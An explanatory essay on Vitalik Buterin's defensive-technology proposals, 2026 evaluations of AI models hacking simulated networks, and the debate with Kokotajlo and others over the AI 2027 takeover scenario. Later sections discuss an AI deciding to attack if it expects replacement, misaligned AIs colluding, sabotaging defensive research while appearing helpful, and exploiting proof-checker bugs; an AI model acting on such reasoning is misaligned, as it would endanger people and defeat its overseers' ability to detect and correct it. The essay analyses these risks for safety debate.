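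Other failures happened because the proofs covered only part of the code. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux, a partly verified cryptography library, could produce different ML-DSA keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. The library's developers hadn't finished the proofs for the code that ran on some processors. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a system that makes zero-knowledge proofs of a program's results. The system's developers had announced a project to verify all its core components, but the work gave strong guarantees only for certain parts.

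Even if the code is perfect, an attacker near a chip can work out its secret key by measuring tiny changes in its power use over hundreds of thousands of encryptions. Researchers have tried to prove that chips resist these side-channel attacks, but they have to assume what the attacker can measure. One common model assumes the attacker can observe only a limited number of points in the circuit. This model leaves out signals that depend on how a value changes, which can reveal both the old value and the new one.

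Buterin's main remedy is to state what a program should do in several ways and have a computer check that they agree. A developer might combine tests, a slow but readable version of the program, and lists of properties suggested by ten friends. This would probably catch the missing rule about signatures, because at least one friend would think of theft. The method works less well if all the friends make the same assumption, or if one AI writes all the lists.

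The theorems themselves are often hard to read. Buterin describes one of his own, about hash-based signatures, as barely readable, and in July 2026 he proposed a language meant to make theorems readable.

For hardware, Buterin points to IRIS, a project that inspects chips with infrared light, which passes through silicon and can show the circuits inside. The light's wavelength is much larger than a modern transistor, so the method can reveal a large added circuit but could miss a small change. He regards IRIS as a starting point and wants factories to design critical chips so that buyers can check them. Better inspection would also help enforce a treaty on AI hardware and could make the soft pause harder to evade.

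### A small core that must not fail

Verifying all software this strictly would be hopeless. Buterin expects AI to produce huge amounts of hasty code, much of it useful despite its bugs. He proposes dividing each system into a small secure core, which developers verify as strictly as they can, and a large outer part that they don't trust. Each outer program runs in a sandbox, which gives it only the permissions it needs.

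On a phone, the core would include the part of the operating system that decides which program may read which data. An AI that took over a photo editor could damage the photos, but it couldn't read the wallet's secret key, because the core wouldn't let the editor access it. Buterin also wants secure cores in Ethereum, in the processors that handle ordinary computing, and in internet-connected devices. He would use gains from AI to make these cores safer and, if possible, smaller.

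At one bug per 10,000 lines, a system of ten million lines has about 1,000 bugs, while a core of 10,000 lines has about one, which developers might be able to find or rule out with a proof.

The sandboxes help only if people keep the permissions narrow. A personal AI assistant is useful because it can read its owner's email and spend their money. An attacker who takes it over can do the same without breaking the core.

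Someone would also have to rebuild the software that hospitals and power companies already use. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls it foolish to have AI agents mass-produce verified replacements for popular programs. Much of what those programs are supposed to do exists only in old emails, bug reports and users' habits, so an AI would have no full specification to verify the replacements against. Ethereum is an unusually easy case because its developers have always had to agree on exactly what the EVM does.

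### AI hackers in 2026

The evidence from 2026 concerns the transition to formally verified software, since almost none of the software under attack had been verified. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI to take over a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder simulated networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defense agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

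On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

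The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no security team was watching. A good team might have noticed the intrusion within five hours. Even so, the models found routes that the designers didn't know about, in a network built to be hard to enter.

They can also find new flaws in real software. Fortune (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had discovered two previously unknown flaws during an OpenAI test and used them in an attack. OpenAI was disclosing both to the software's maintainers. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite ones.

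Criminals mostly used simpler methods. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

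That is encouraging, but it may not stay true for long. The Astra models got into Zero Energy, a hardened network, so attackers with an equally capable open model could probably get past defenses that work today. A week after its reassuring report, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Defenders are using the same abilities. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. These numbers show that developers are finding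 flaws much faster, but they don't measure how many flaws are left.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is more confident. After using AI to hunt for bugs, its team concluded that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can finally find them all, though the team had to put other priorities aside to do the work. Buterin cites this in support of his endgame, and notes that Mozilla's post doesn't mention formal verification. Mozilla's experience is better evidence than his AI-generated trendline because it comes from people who secure a browser, one of the most heavily attacked kinds of software. But it's still a developer's judgment about its own product, and attackers haven't had years to prove it wrong.

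Mozilla also has a skilled security team and can send a fix to most Firefox users within days, which most defenders can't match. A water company could pay $168 to have an AI attack its network before a criminal does. But fixing the vulnerabilities might mean shutting down equipment or replacing controllers whose manufacturer no longer exists, so the company's transition could last as long as the old equipment stays in use.

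## Whether the defenses hold against superintelligence: Buterin and his critics

Secure software would block only one of the ways an AI could take over. Buterin considers the others too in *My response to AI 2027*. He grants nearly everything in *AI 2027* up to the last step, in which the AI kills everyone, but disputes that this step would be easy. He expects superintelligence later than 2027, but doesn't argue about its timing or about whether it would be dangerous by default.

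In the scenario's bad ending, an AI called Consensus-1 dominates the world by 2030. It spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then decides that people are in the way. It releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

### The second-strongest AI

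Buterin's case against this ending has four steps:

1. In the scenario, technology advances so fast that by 2029 doctors can cure cancer and aging, and people can upload their minds to computers.
2. Technology that powerful would improve defenses too. If the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters, germ-killing lamps and virus sensors in buildings.
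3. *AI 2027* nevertheless leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they are now.
4. A quick, clean victory for the leading AI is therefore unlikely, provided that someone else can use the new technology against it.

For airborne diseases, Buterin guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately telling people they are infected by a factor of 3, and modestly boosting the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. He admits that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and that these measures do nothing about killer drones the size of mosquitoes, but he doubts that drones could kill everyone suddenly.

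The defenses could serve Buterin's purpose without completely defeating an attack. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking.

How well deterrence works depends on what the AI expects if it doesn't attack. Suppose it values total control at 100 and a failed attack at 0. If it expects peace to be worth 90, any chance of failure above 10% will deter it. If it expects its makers to replace it next year, peace may be worth only 20, and it would attack even with a 75% chance of failing. An AI whose lead is growing could also wait until its attack is nearly certain to succeed, so deterrence would only postpone the attack.

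### Three conditions

Buterin names three conditions that these defenses need in order to protect more than a few hobbyists:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
- The leading AI can't hack every country's or city's defenses at once.
- It doesn't control public debate so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

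On the first, Buterin thinks governments might all depend on one supplier, such as the American data company Palantir, or might choose open-source and locally developed tools. On the second, he relies on his view that cybersecurity will ultimately favor defenders.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and answered it passage by passage. He accepts that the three conditions could prevent a sudden, clean strike, and suspects that real events would be messier than his scenario. But he doesn't think the conditions would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. For example, France might protect its power grid from hackers and still face a huge robot army built in the United States and China.

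Lukas Finnveden, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Buterin's first condition is meant to rule out such an army, since no single AI would control all the forces even within the United States. Finnveden doubted that AI police could resist an AI military, but suggested that a government might buy its military AI from several companies. That would help only if the companies' AIs didn't work together.

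### A personal AI against persuasion

The third condition fails if an AI convinces people that there is no threat, or that anyone who builds defenses is a criminal. Buterin hopes that a more fragmented internet will make it harder to persuade everyone at once. He also wants people to have a personal AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them, and warns them about attempts to manipulate them online. Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that checks links and rumors on the user's phone, is a simple early version.

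He had described a similar idea in the 80,000 Hours interview. Rob Wiblin had raised the problem that defenders can change a computer's code when an AI finds a flaw in it, but can't rewrite people. Buterin proposed putting a protective machine between each person and the world. Some crypto wallets already did this in a small way. One called Rabby showed users what a transaction would do before they signed it, and it had recently caught some scams.

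Getting everyone to use such an AI within the few years in *AI 2027*'s timeline would be hard, so Buterin settles for protecting the people who make the decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at certain companies. He finds that many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

Kokotajlo asks who would supply the personal AI. In the scenario, the leading American company, OpenBrain, has no trustworthy rival close behind it. The main Chinese company, DeepCent, has been as reckless as OpenBrain, and American leaders wouldn't trust its product anyway.

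Scams are also easier to defend against than persuasion by a superintelligence. A person who loses money to a scam soon finds out, and wallet developers can learn from the case. But someone persuaded to trust an untrustworthy AI may not find out until it is too late to warn anyone.

### How far ahead the leader is

Buterin concedes the main limit of his argument, which is that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up.

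Most of his policies are therefore meant to keep the gap small. He opposes building one dominant AI, even a well-meaning one, because people would have no way to resist if it turned out to be hostile. He opposes a race to beat China for the same reason. He wants AI capabilities to spread, partly through open models and publicly funded AI, but he doesn't think openness justifies speeding up the most advanced research. He would also slow the arrival of superintelligence, preferably with a treaty on the most advanced hardware, with no exemption for militaries.

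Kokotajlo agrees that hostility to open models is becoming riskier, and that people shouldn't assume one dominant AI is the only way forward. But he expects the leading companies to buy, partner with or crush their competitors. He also thinks a six-month lead is probably too much for the defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of each other, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

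Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might seize power, replied that six months seemed fine, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. The two are partly talking about different kinds of attack. If an AI's relevant abilities double every six months, a six-month lead makes it twice as capable as its rival. If AI speeds up its own development until they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. It might still have to wait for factories to be built, which would give defenders some of the time Davidson expects.

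Only months of progress separated GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got into the Zero Energy network, from the Astra models, which did. No AI was defending the network, so the test doesn't show what would happen if Sol defended it against Astra. But it suggests that a lead of a few months could be enough for Buterin's second condition to fail. Because hacking doesn't require factories, that could happen long before anyone has built a robot army.

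Michael Nielsen, a scientist known for his work on quantum computing, had doubts about any balance of power among AIs. He observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that information markets often end with one winner taking most of the business. Buterin had made much the same point about AI in the essay Nielsen was discussing, so the two agree that such a balance would be hard to keep.

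### Whose side the defending AIs are on

A strong second-place AI doesn't help unless it is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers intended. Kokotajlo considers this the main gap in Buterin's argument. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain thinks it has. A smaller company might find a method in 2028, but by then the leading AI would be strong enough to sabotage it.

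Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thought the more important question was whether people could by then tell if an AI was aligned. The leading AIs would have to keep any reliable test secret from people. Lifland expected that a full superintelligence could probably do this, but an AI only somewhat smarter than people might find it difficult.

The researcher Abram Demski doubted that the second-strongest AI would be on a different side from the strongest. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so they could fail to invent a defense that would stop them, or invent a bad version of it.

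Davidson thought companies might be able to detect this sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it not to.

Kokotajlo replied that if OpenAI's leaders really cared about preventing the concentration of power, they would be developing better ways to govern the company and lobbying to make these mandatory. In his view they aren't, but this isn't treated as proof that the company is evil, because people disagree about what it should do. He argued that an AI could likewise make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would work.

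Finnveden objected that OpenAI would change if the US government and most of civil society pressed it to, and that a company's whole staff could pressure its AI in the same way. Kokotajlo granted this, but he expects the company's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to be suspicious. So they disagree mostly about how people inside AI companies would behave.

Having several rival AIs might not help either. Finnveden thought that if they were all misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make a deal with people instead. One AI could expose the others in exchange for a reward, and people could back that promise with courts and contracts. The conspirators would have less reason to trust each other, because they would all be planning to lie and break the law.

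Thane Ruthenis, another contributor, dismissed such deals as fake because people couldn't enforce them. The AI might offer tools for checking that it was honoring the deal, but Ruthenis expected it to design even mathematically verifiable tools to exploit bugs in the proof checker or in human understanding.

Finnveden favored trying to make deals but didn't expect them to reliably prevent a takeover. He thought there was less than a 50% chance that people would make a generous offer, even if it could save humanity. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually get good at making useful deals, while people might not.

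An AI would find it hard to exploit bugs in several proof checkers if different teams had written each one. Ruthenis's worry about human understanding is harder to answer. Verified software still depends less on loyal AIs than the rest of Buterin's plan does, because nobody has an equivalent check for a new vaccine or for political advice.

### Whether anyone installs the defenses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligence would kill everyone, hadn't yet read the essay when he joined the thread. He repeated his challenge to anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead. Some people had developed delusions while talking to chatbots, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it and why no one had built it beforehand. He added that even COVID hadn't led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily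 in defenses.

Buterin had offered similar evidence himself. In 2024 he complained to 80,000 Hours that many basic defenses against disease still weren't happening, even though they would need no coercion and at most perhaps $5 billion of government money.

Nielsen argues that markets supply too little safety because it benefits everyone, including people who don't pay for it. The makers of COVID vaccines, for example, kept almost none of the value they created. He called Buterin's vision "terrific" but wanted to know how the market should change. Buterin's later liability proposal is a partial answer because it would make insecure equipment expensive to own. The proposal would do less for clean air, since it is hard to prove where someone caught a disease.

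Partial adoption would greatly weaken the defenses. Buterin's factor of 18 assumes that each measure reaches everyone. If each measure independently worked in only half of the situations where people might infect each other, together they would reduce transmission about threefold. Someone with measles, who infects around 15 people when nobody is immune, would still infect about five.

Buterin concedes that some of his defenses are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. He replies that *AI 2027* describes a world with far better technology, where machines could install the defenses quickly. Here he answers the complaint that governments are slow, but he doesn't explain why the machines would be working for the defenders.

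Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, running to about 2035, in which the misaligned AIs win the trust of political and business leaders but still fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defensive tools, because nobody would be able to build them until 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be undermining them. The request is reasonable, because Buterin makes a good case that the defenses are possible but doesn't say who would build each one, or when.

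### Dangers that defense may not cover

The computer scientist Wei Dai, whose 1998 proposal for digital money was a forerunner of Bitcoin, liked the direction of Buterin's 2023 essay but worried that AI might by its nature work against defense, decentralization and democracy. He argued that an AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error, but teaching one to protect them from manipulation is much harder. Copies of one AI can also coordinate more easily than people can, so they might take over large parts of the economy. And AI may advance science faster than wisdom, because scientific questions have clearer right answers to train on.

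Wiblin put another of Dai's arguments to Buterin in the 80,000 Hours interview. Dai argued that AI will probably speed up many fields of research at once, and that a single field that favors attackers could be enough to cause extinction. Buterin replied that strong defenses in one field can make up for weak ones in another. He said cannons made castles useless, but he wasn't sure that war as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He thought the world might end up reasonably safe after a rocky transition.

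That reply works for weapons that leave enough survivors to adapt. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could destroy civilization and would be trivial to make if anyone knew how. Nobody knows whether any exist. If they do, he thinks the only sensible policy is to avoid discovering them, and d/acc offers no way to do that.

Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, because hunting them requires universal surveillance, which a hostile AI could turn against people. Kokotajlo also prefers armor where it is practical, but he thinks superintelligence is like murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armor. In his view, the most powerful AIs must be aligned, though weaker ones might safely be misaligned.

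### Slowing down without a world ruler

In the 2024 interview, Buterin hadn't decided whether any field would need to slow down. He worried that a body set up to enforce an AI pause might go on to ban genetic engineering that makes people smarter, and he asked what the extra time would be for.

Wiblin thought Buterin's hope of merging people with AI was probably false. He expected dangerous AI to arrive first, and compared the merger to building an airplane around a bird, where the bird would only slow the plane down. Buterin answered that flying is a much better-defined task than thinking, which depends partly on social skills that people have evolved over a long time. He added that companies train AIs on human writing, so in a sense they are already building around the bird. But he acknowledged that competition might eventually eliminate the human part of the merger.

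By July 2025 Buterin clearly favored slowing superintelligence down. He repeated this in March 2026 when he debated the e/acc advocate Guillaume Verdon on *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode from a16z crypto, part of Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. According to Coinlive, a crypto news site, he said human-level AI would be safer in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay worthwhile and a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable, but he doubted that humanity could really choose.

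He named two main risks in the debate. One was that powerful AI would spread to people who would use it to cause a catastrophe. The other was permanent authoritarian control, without the weaknesses and escape routes that all past dictatorships had. Coinlive reported that the second risk was the one that kept him awake at night.

Those two fears call for different policies, because spreading AI widely makes it harder for one ruler to dominate but also gives more people the means to cause a catastrophe. Buterin proposes building defenses while slowing development of the most advanced systems, so that people are better protected by the time dangerous abilities become common.

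Kokotajlo would rely more on international control. He thinks attackers generally have the advantage with AI, but that governments could still jointly regulate its development through a body no more dictatorial than the UN Security Council. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that any of the council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and that two of them, the United States and China, are the countries racing to build the technology. A body that either country could block would probably not become the world government Buterin fears, but it would also struggle to enforce a pause.
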